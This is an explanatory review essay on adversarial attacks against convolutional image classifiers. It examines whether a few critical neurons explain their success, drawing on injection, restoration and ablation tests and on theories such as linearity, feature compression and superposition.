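# Adversarial attacks on convolutional image classifiers and whether a few critical neurons are responsible for their success

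## What it would mean for a few neurons to be responsible

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, are highly vulnerable to such attacks. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts the tiny colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 92.27% accuracy. A strong attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero on the images it had labelled correctly.

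To label an image, a convolutional classifier computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, the outputs of its "neurons". An attack may work through a few neurons that strongly influence the decision, or it may push a great many neurons slightly in the wrong direction. Engineers could repair or switch off a few neurons, but they could not fix a weakness spread across many neurons this way. But the claim that a few neurons are responsible has several meanings, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

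### From image to label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of learned weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, and a simple function then typically turns negative sums into zero. Each filter produces one grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. These values are the channel's activation for the image. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to all the channels from the layer before it. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) illustrate a typical network whose last convolutional layer yields 512 channels of 14 by 14 values. They note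 that filters near the input respond to lines and colours, while filters near the output respond to parts of objects, such as a cat's head or a car wheel.

A final dense layer turns these features into one score per class, the logit, which is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), without changing their order, so the label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

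Coppola and Lee treat the network as two parts, split at a chosen layer. The first part turns the image into that layer's channels, and the second turns those channels into logits. As long as no connection bypasses the layer, an attack can change the label only by changing these channels. The full set of channels therefore always accounts for the error, and the open question is how few would be enough.

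### How an attack builds its image

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. An altered version x′ of a correctly classified image x is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label, its pixel values are still valid, and its distance from x is at most ε (epsilon). The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the limit is |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Coppola and Lee set ε to 8/255 for colour images, which is eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and to 0.30 for handwritten digits.

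Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack that follows the gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. FGSM takes a single step, moving each value by the full ε in that direction. With ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, it produced an error rate of 87.15% in a convolutional network. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as a sign that networks behave almost linearly. This is one of several rival explanations for why adversarial examples exist.

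Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π (the projection) moves any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses came out very close to one another, but the altered images themselves lay about as far apart as random points within the limit. One photograph thus has many different adversarial versions of nearly equal strength. A list of "the neurons the attack uses" that rests on a single version of each image may partly reflect where the attack happened to start.

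A weakness of PGD is that the experimenter must guess its fixed step size. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step automatically. It begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image found. With the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that read ballots, concentrated on Auto-PGD because earlier comparisons had found it superior in most cases, against both convolutional networks and transformers.

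Even good gradient attacks can fail on networks that aren't robust. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the standard loss is nearly zero and no longer gives the attack a useful direction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a ResNet-20 that still labelled 16% of images correctly under an iterative gradient attack with no effective limit on pixel changes, when its accuracy should have been zero. Anyone who alters a network and then finds it harder to attack has to rule out this kind of failure.

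### What counts as a neuron, and how many are "a few"

In most work on convolutional networks, a neuron is a whole channel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define the output of a layer's m-th neuron as the m-th channel of its feature map, and Li and colleagues use "neuron" and "filter" interchangeably. *Feature Visualization* uses "neuron" only for a single position within a channel. By that definition, a layer of 512 channels, each with 14 by 14 values, has 100,352 neurons rather than 512.

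Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, work instead with the inputs to the layer that computes the logits. Their VGG-19 network has 512 of these inputs, each a single number. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, apply the term to a single weight. They warn that setting one weight to zero cuts one connection and does not switch off a unit. A 3-by-3 filter with 512 input channels has 4,608 weights, so a "neuron" in their sense can be less than a four-thousandth of a neuron in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. From here on, "neuron" means one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer unless otherwise stated.

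The size of the layer matters just as much. Coppola and Lee examined the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, which has 16 channels, so three channels are almost a fifth of it. Three channels would be 0.6% of the final layer of VGG-19. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives the final layer of ResNet-50 as 2,048 channels, so 1% of it is about twenty. *DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied four networks whose last layers had 200, 256, 512 and 640 nodes, so 1% was between two and six nodes.

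The count can also depend on which layer is examined. In an ordinary network, every second-layer filter takes input from all the first-layer channels, so a disturbance in three first-layer channels can reach every channel in later layers. The same attack could therefore appear to involve a few neurons in the first layer and many in the last.

It also matters whether the same few neurons are responsible for every image. Suri and Evans rank neurons separately for each image, while Gao and colleagues add up changes over many images to produce one fixed list. An attack could work through two neurons on each image and still involve hundreds across a whole test set, in which case there would be no short list of neurons to repair.

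### Four claims and their tests

The weakest claim is that the attack changes certain neurons most. To test it, researchers need only run the clean and attacked images through the network and compare the activations. They summarize the differences in a sensitivity score, which each study defines differently. Gao and colleagues, for instance, sum the absolute difference |g(x) − g(x′)| for each node over the training images, where g(x) denotes the features entering the last layer. Coppola and Lee object that such rankings show a correlation between attack and activation, but not how any channel makes the network fail. A neuron's activation may change greatly even when the later layers give it almost no weight.

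A stronger claim is that changing these neurons alone would fool the network. To check this with the injection test, the experimenter runs the clean image up to the chosen layer, replaces the selected channels' values with those from the attacked image, and runs the rest of the network. If the predicted label flips, changing those channels is enough to cause the error.

The restoration test checks whether undoing the change in these neurons would rescue the prediction. It runs the network on the attacked image but sets the selected channels to their clean values. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide written for language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this denoising, call the opposite procedure of injecting attacked values into a clean run noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose the network predicts the correct label as long as either of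 two channels is clean. Injecting the attacked values into one channel then has no effect on the prediction, but restoring either one rescues it. If the network instead needs both channels clean, injecting into either one breaks the prediction, and restoring only one does not rescue it.

The asymmetry arises because restoring a set of channels in an attacked run produces exactly the same layer activations as injecting the attack into all the other channels of a clean run. A successful restoration therefore shows that the other channels could not have caused the error by themselves, but it does not show that the restored channels could have.

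The most useful claim for a defender is that removing these neurons would make the network harder to attack while keeping it accurate. The removal test, also called ablation or masking, sets the chosen neurons to zero and measures accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Both measurements are needed because a network that can no longer recognise images has not been protected. The attack should also be adaptive, meaning it is recomputed against the altered network, because adversarial images made for the intact network may fail on the altered one only because they were not designed for it. Heimersheim and Nanda caution more generally that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and that removing neurons tends to push a network further from its normal states than swapping their activations does.

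Each of the three interventions needs a control that applies the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Overwriting any three of 16 channels with values from an attacked image may do some harm, and zeroing almost any part of a network may disrupt a finely tuned attack. The effect of the suspected neurons is therefore evidence that they are responsible only if it is larger than the effect of the random ones. For ResNet-20, Coppola and Lee could test all 560 possible sets of three channels instead of a random sample. Gao and colleagues compared their mask with a random mask of the same size. Even when the number of neurons is matched, the size of the disturbance in an injection test is not, because channels that an attack changes a lot receive a larger disturbance than randomly chosen ones.

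### An example with four channels

Even in a very small case, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the margin on a clean image is 1.7, and the last layer takes input from four channels, A, B, C and D, each averaged to a single number. A channel's margin weight is its weight towards the correct class minus its weight towards the strongest rival. An attack lowers all four activations, and the margin falls by the sum of each channel's drop times its margin weight.

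| Channel | Activation falls by | Margin weight | Margin lost | Margin if only this channel is attacked | Margin if only this channel is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.45 | −0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.55 |

The total loss is 2.45, so the margin drops from 1.7 to −0.75 and the label flips. A score based on the size of the change would give A by far the highest score, although A accounts for only about a tenth of the loss. Suri and Evans avoid this mistake by dividing the margin by the weight difference, which gives the change a neuron would need to flip the label by itself. A would need to fall by 34, and the attack lowered it by 5. B would need to change by about 1.13, and the attack changed it by 1.

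Injecting B's attacked value alone therefore leaves a margin of 0.20 and a correct label. But restoring B alone raises the margin from −0.75 to 0.75 and corrects the prediction, which restoring any other single channel fails to do. An experimenter who only injected single channels would conclude that no neuron is responsible, while one who only restored them would conclude that B is. Injecting B and C together flips the label, with a margin of −0.30, but so does injecting B and A, with a margin of −0.05. A's effect is small, but it is enough to flip the label once B has removed most of the margin.

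Removing B can also change how the network classifies the clean image. If B's clean activation is 2, setting it to zero takes away 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 of support, and the margin on that image falls to −1.3. The network therefore needs the same channel whose restoration defeats the attack. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves the general point for an idealised transformer with a linear output. Swapping a component changes the score by its weight times the *change* in its activation, while removing it changes the score by its weight times the *whole* activation, and neither quantity limits the other.

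Removing A, the channel that changes most, would reduce the clean margin only slightly and would not help against the attack. If A's clean activation is 6, the clean margin falls to 1.4, and the same attack still lowers it to −0.8. Removal works best on channels that are inactive on clean images and that the attack activates in favour of a wrong class. Zeroing such a channel does not affect the output on clean images and removes its entire contribution to the attack, at least until the attacker finds another way to cause the error. Only experiments can show how common such channels are in trained networks.

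The arithmetic is exact here because the last layer only adds and the example keeps the same rival class throughout. Channels in earlier layers pass through further filters and cut-offs, so one channel's effect can depend on another's state. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that swapping a language model's components one at a time generally cannot establish whether an effect still holds when another component also changes. The dependence can be slight. In one well-studied pair of components in the language model GPT-2 small, changing the earlier one altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. But measuring this required intervening on both components at once, and adding up single-channel results from an early convolutional layer requires the same check.

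## What theories of adversarial examples predict about concentration

Few of the rival explanations for adversarial examples mention individual neurons, but each has consequences for how many of them an attack needs.

### Adding up small changes

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014 starts from a linear score, s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. For such a score the FGSM step is the most damaging change within the limit ε. It moves each input according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by

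ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Suppose 1,000 inputs have weights of size 0.1, and ε is 0.01. Each input shifts the score by 0.001, and together they shift it by 1.0. Shielding any ten inputs from the attack would reduce the total shift by only 1%.

Suppose instead that ten of the weights have size 9 and the other 990 are tiny, with absolute values that add up to 10. The sum of absolute weights is still 100, so the attack still shifts the score by 1.0, but ten inputs now supply 0.9 of that shift. Shielding those ten inputs would defeat most of the attack. The linear account fits both cases equally well because its formula uses only the sum.

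The two cases respond differently to random noise. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the weighted sum typically shifts by ε√(Σwᵢ²), which is about 0.03 with equal weights and 0.28 with uneven weights. The attack is therefore 32 times as strong as noise when the weights are equal, but only 3.5 times as strong when they are uneven. A classifier that tolerates random noise but fails against an attack of the same size looks more like the equal-weight case.

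This conclusion about pixels doesn't extend to neurons, because an attack can change nearly every pixel and still act through a few neurons. A filter also adds up its inputs, so hundreds of tiny changes can produce one large change in a single channel. A first-layer filter's output can again change by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights, which is relevant to the correlation between kernel size and vulnerability that Coppola and Lee report.

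Linearity also can't be the whole explanation. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) cites evidence that linear classifiers can learn to resist attacks. This is consistent with the formula, because small perturbations have little effect on a classifier's output when the sum of its absolute weights is small enough.

### Vulnerability without training

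Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that untrained networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which is evidence against the idea that attacks depend on special neurons that form during training. Their theorem covers convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. With probability at least 0.95, one step along the gradient reverses the sign. For typical inputs, the length of this step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the step length is about ‖x‖/388, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture.

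The proof combines three properties that hold with high probability. The output on the original image is at most a constant a in absolute value, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. A further argument shows that a single step also works.

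The third property holds because the gradient's largest entry shrinks towards zero as the image grows. The gradient's overall length does not shrink, so the sensitivity must be spread over more and more input values. The weights of all channels in a layer also come from the same distribution, and no channel has a learned role. Some channels will matter more than others by chance, but adversarial examples do not require special learned neurons.

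A few critical neurons could still be a cause of adversarial examples in trained networks, which could have a concentrated weakness as well as the general weakness of random networks. Training increases the margins on clean images and can make some filters far more influential than others. The theorem also doesn't cover many practical designs, because it requires a fixed number of layers, a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last condition rules out ReLU, the common function that turns negative sums into zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it.

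The theorem implies that larger images need smaller changes per pixel to fool a classifier. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. They trained 192 networks, most of them convolutional, and measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

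Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels multiplies the number of inputs by 39. If the total length of the perturbation stayed constant, as in the theorem, the mean squared change should fall 39-fold. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell about sixfold on pictures of food and more than twentyfold on identifying which AI generator had made an image. For an undefended ResNet-50, it fell about eightfold on food and 130-fold on identifying the generator. Higher resolution therefore made attacks easier, but the size of the effect varied with the network and the task.

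Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked theories that attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. These theories assume that the images of each class are spread widely through the space of possible images. Real classes occupied such small volumes that the best-known guarantee became meaningless, because its lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero. They did not determine whether the data or the architecture causes the trend, and they measured pixels rather than channels.

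Another explanation based on dimension suggests that attacks can succeed by changing an image in many different directions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined a WideResNet-28-10 that correctly labelled 94.78% of clean images and no attacked images. The images that the network assigned to a class varied along far more independent directions than natural images of that class did. Blocking one direction in pixel space would therefore probably leave many others open to attack.

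### One direction can involve many neurons

The theory of feature compression seems to favour concentration. It holds that a network uses only a small part of the information that separates two classes. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) gave an early version, noting that classifiers of handwritten digits reduce 784 pixel values to ten outputs. In *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2024; appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues compared networks with an ideal classifier that assigns each input to the nearest known example.

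In the simplest case, there are d classes, each with one random example made up of d values. The examples lie about √(2d) apart, so an attacker must move an input by half that distance to fool the ideal classifier. A network that gives the correct class a score of 1 and all others 0 can be fooled by a change whose size doesn't grow with d, so its robustness can be as little as 1/√d of the ideal.

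Let θ be the angle between the direct path to the nearest example of another class and the gradient, the direction in which the network's scores change fastest. If the gradient has a similar length throughout, an attacker who follows it needs only about |cos θ| of the change that the direct path would require. For four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, the theory predicted that attacks on an Inception-ResNet-v2 network would need 3% to 8% of the direct path's change, and the attacks found needed 6% to 8%. The agreement is encouraging, but four images of one breed are a small test. On handwritten digits, the prediction was close for four of five images and too low by more than half for the other.

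The network in this theory depends on a narrow set of features, but it need not depend on few neurons. A feature here is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many numbers. Gao, Lu and colleagues trained a linear network with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons. Its decision depended on a single direction in the input, but any number of the hidden neurons could have helped to compute it. If a direction involves all 512 channels of a layer equally, each channel supplies less than 0.2% of the effect, so an attack along that one direction is spread widely across neurons.

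*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes a prediction about neurons themselves, in networks where a few filters hold most of a layer's weight, which makes the other filters easy to delete. The linear formula shows why this concentration might make a network more vulnerable to attack. Suppose the absolute weights in a layer of 100 neurons add up to 100. If each neuron's absolute weights add up to 1, changing every input by 0.01 can move each neuron by up to 0.01. If five neurons have absolute weights that add up to 18 each, the same attack can move each of those five by up to 0.18. The vulnerability also depends on how much weight the next layer gives those five neurons.

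To test the prediction, Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushed weight into fewer filters. Accuracy under the Auto-PGD attack fell as the weight became more concentrated. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, made all the networks more robust, but those with more concentrated weight remained less robust than the others.

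A second experiment used fully connected networks and universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a classifier on most images. Concentrating the weight in fewer neurons made these patterns more effective. Increasing all the weights made the networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not with a universal pattern. These results fit the idea that a few dominant neurons create a weakness shared by many images.

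These experiments compare whole networks, some of them trained with a penalty designed to produce dominant filters. They show that concentrating weight can make a network more vulnerable, but they do not show that attacks on an ordinary network act mainly through its largest filters. Settling that question would require an injection or restoration test on those filters.

Using fewer connections can also make a classifier more robust. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found this for classifiers whose input features each depended on only a few pixels. The two results are compatible because fewer connections can reduce the sum of absolute weights, while moving the same total into fewer neurons raises the largest sum.

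### Features that share neurons

Another influential explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that classifiers learn to rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can disrupt. On this view, an attack changes information that the network normally uses to classify images. The theory does not specify whether one channel or hundreds represent such a pattern, so it makes no prediction about concentration. It does suggest that removing the channels involved would reduce accuracy on clean images.

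Gao, Lu and colleagues object that a non-robust feature may be just the part of a robust feature that the network uses. They also cite work in which networks trained only on supposedly robust features still failed against stronger attacks.

Superposition is a theory of how networks store features. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. There isn't room for all these directions to be at right angles, so they overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the apparent strength of feature j as

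aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), for all i other than j

where aᵢ is the true strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is the interference from other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target. This is the linear account again, with features in place of pixels.

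Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped at one point, when features settled into pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

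Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real convolutional network is weaker. Nobody can count the features in ResNet18 directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition. But this tests only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test the reverse because they had no way to alter superposition in ResNet18.

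Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap between classes by narrowing the layer before the output. In a simple artificial task, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction. They then tested vision transformers, which are image classifiers with a different design from convolutional networks. When ten CIFAR-10 classes were represented in two dimensions, the overlap between classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

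Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this theory to non-robust features. In toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of them. The adversarially trained networks needed less superposition because they stored fewer features. But the set-up made this outcome likely. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the attack could change an input by roughly 1, about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. Strong and weak features may be much less clearly divided in a real classifier.

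If superposition is common in convolutional networks, single channels are a poor unit for studying attacks. An attack along one feature's direction could appear to involve hundreds of channels. Injecting the channels one at a time would have only small effects, and removing any one of them would damage every other feature that shares it.

### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described superposition in an image classifier, now rejects that interpretation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis also worked when they wrote their paper. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network in which some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's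 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in the network's late layers on flaws in its architecture and on weak research tools. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

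However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and to split some neurons with mixed responses into simpler features. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and the essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. The improved network is also not the original InceptionV1, whose architecture still produces messy late layers when retrained.

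If Cammarata is right, a channel is a sensible unit for injection, restoration and removal tests, but that wouldn't mean only a few channels matter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the neurons a language model uses to recall a fact generally represented related concepts, yet making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them. An attack on an image classifier could likewise work through many neurons, each with a clear meaning.

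## Which neurons an attack changes most

Theory does not establish how many neurons an attack needs, so researchers have ranked the neurons of trained networks by how much an attack changes their activations. Such a ranking alone cannot show which neurons cause the error, but several studies have used one to draw conclusions about causes, some with supporting experiments.

### Scoring neurons by their change

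In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang and colleagues define the sensitivity of neuron m as

σ(m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖Fₘ(xᵢ) − Fₘ(xᵢ′)‖₁

Here Fₘ(xᵢ) is the channel's map of d values for clean image i, xᵢ′ is the attacked version of that image, and N is the number of images. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences, so the score is the average absolute change per position in the channel. Within each layer, Zhang and colleagues sort the channels by this score and call the top k the sensitive neurons. In most of their experiments, k was a tenth of the layer, or about 51 channels in a layer of 512.

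Researchers studied VGG-16 and Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet. They ranked neurons by how much PGD attacks changed them, usually with ε = 8/255. In the layers they plotted, the top tenth of the channels changed far more than the rest. Adversarial training lowered the scores of all the channels.

The gap does not by itself show that the change is concentrated in a few neurons, because the top neurons in any ranking score higher than the rest. If the 512 scores were drawn at random from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the top tenth would still account for about 33% of the total change. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their gap with a baseline of this kind.

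Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which push an image towards a wrong class chosen by the attacker. In early layers, attacks towards ten different classes changed similar channels the most. In late layers, the most-changed channels varied a lot with the target, so no single short list covers every attack. They attribute this difference to early layers detecting edges and textures that all classes share, while late channels detect features of particular classes.

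Zhang and colleagues compared layers by dividing each channel's change by the size of its clean activation. In VGG-16 at ε = 8/255, the average ratio rose from 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 in the thirteenth and last. With adversarial training, the ratios in these layers were 0.42 and 0.66.

The ratio jumped each time a ReLU turned negative values into zero, for example from 1.18 to 9.96 just after the tenth layer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLUs amplify the error, but a ReLU can only preserve or narrow the gap between two numbers. The ratio more likely jumps because many channels have activations near zero on clean images after the ReLU, so dividing even a small change by the clean activation gives a huge ratio.

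*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found a less even pattern across layers. After correcting for layer size, it located much of the disturbance at a few transitions between consecutive layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) counted the neurons in vision transformers that were among the most important for the attacked image but not for the clean one, and found few in the first three layers. However, an attack concentrated in a few layers can still involve most of the neurons within them.

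### Do the most-changed neurons drive the error?

Zhang and colleagues argue that sensitive neurons contribute most to the wrong answer. They checked this in the layer just before the logits, where a neuron's contribution to the target class is its activation on the attacked image times its weight for that class. They compared the ranking by contribution with the ranking by sensitivity.

On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428 over the ten target classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On ImageNet it exceeded 0.40 for more than half of the 200 classes. The rankings are related, but only loosely, since a correlation of 0.43 leaves about four fifths of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Part of the correlation may also arise because the contribution score uses the whole activation rather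 than the change, so a channel whose values are generally large will tend to score high on both measures.

A second comparison, restricted to the top 20 neurons in each ranking, gave an average similarity of 0.554 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their printed formula would give 0.5 for two lists of 20 with no neurons in common, and it could not give a score as low as the 0.46 they report for one class. They probably calculated the scores with a different formula, so the size of the overlap is hard to judge.

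They also weakened neurons directly in VGG-16, multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive tenth by a factor β below 1. For comparison, they did the same in another copy of the network to an equal number of neurons chosen at random from the less sensitive ones. At β = 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but the one with weakened sensitive neurons did better under attack. With further weakening, it did worse than the comparison network. At about β = 0.7, it could no longer classify even clean images, while the comparison network still could.

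The sensitive neurons therefore matter for ordinary classification, and weakening them protects the network only within a narrow range. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the sensitivity score favours channels with large values, and multiplying by 0.7 removes a larger absolute amount from those channels.

In the most practical test, Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-16 to keep its sensitive neurons stable. They added a penalty to adversarial training that grew with the difference between a neuron's activations on clean and attacked images, and applied it in the last six convolutional layers. Adversarial training alone gave 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 37.4% under PGD. Penalising the most sensitive tenth of neurons raised these figures to 86.0% and 39.6%. Penalising all the neurons gave 85.2% and 37.9%, and penalising a random tenth gave 83.5% and 35.5%. On ImageNet, stabilising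 the sensitive neurons of ResNet-18 raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%.

Penalising sensitive neurons instead of random ones made a difference of about four points, which is evidence that the score identifies something useful for training. The effect is small compared with the remaining error, since PGD still fooled the best network on three images in five. The penalty is also larger for neurons that change more, so unless its overall weight was adjusted, the two groups differed in how strongly they were penalised as well as in which neurons were chosen. Training also changes weights throughout these layers, so the improvement may not come only from the penalised neurons.

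### Suppressing one class and promoting another

A score based on absolute change discards the direction of the change. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) tracked that direction in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. An attack can suppress evidence for the correct class, promote evidence for a wrong one, or do both.

They first divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, then removed the perturbation from one square at a time and measured how far the correct class's logit recovered and how far the target class's logit fell. They labelled a square as mainly suppressing the correct class if the recovery was more than twice the fall, and as mainly promoting the target class if the reverse was true. In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel that the attack caused to be classified as a bullfrog, the suppressing squares lay on the dog's face.

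Suppressing the original class alone could require a larger distortion. In one example, Xu and colleagues took an attack that made a classifier label a flatworm as a "knot" and restricted it to the region that supported "flatworm". The largest distortion in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2, because the attack could no longer reach the area where it had promoted "knot".

Attacks did not need to alter most of the pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, normally altered about 268,000 pixel values per image when attacking a 101-layer ResNet. When Xu and colleagues confined it to the most influential squares of pixels, it altered about 21,000, or 8% as many. It still succeeded every time, and the overall distortion was only slightly larger. Like the linear account, this result does not show whether a few neurons are responsible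 for an attack's success.

To study neurons, they turned to ResNet-152 and a method called network dissection, which compares each channel's active region with images whose pixels people have labelled with concepts such as colours, materials, parts and objects. For each channel k they set a threshold that only the top 5% of its activations exceed. The positions above the threshold form a mask Mₖ, and the sensitivity score is the average distance between the masks for the clean and attacked images:

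v(k) = average of ‖Mₖ(x) − Mₖ(x′)‖₂

Since a mask contains only ones and zeros, the distance is the square root of the number of positions that switch on or off. For example, if 100 positions switch, the distance is 10. The threshold adapts to each channel, so a channel doesn't score high just because its values are large.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the most sensitive channels were also the ones that matched recognisable concepts. They took the top 10 to 100 channels in each of four layers, added up how well each matched the labelled concepts, and compared the total with those of random groups of the same size. In most cases a random group had less than a 5% chance of matching the concepts at least as well. The link was stronger in the two deeper layers, where more channels detected objects and parts.

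The difference also became more significant as the group grew from 10 to 100 channels, but larger groups give smaller p-values even when the average difference stays the same. The test shows that attacks disturb channels that carry meaningful information, which fits the idea that attacks exploit features the network normally uses. It doesn't measure how much any of these channels contributed to an error.

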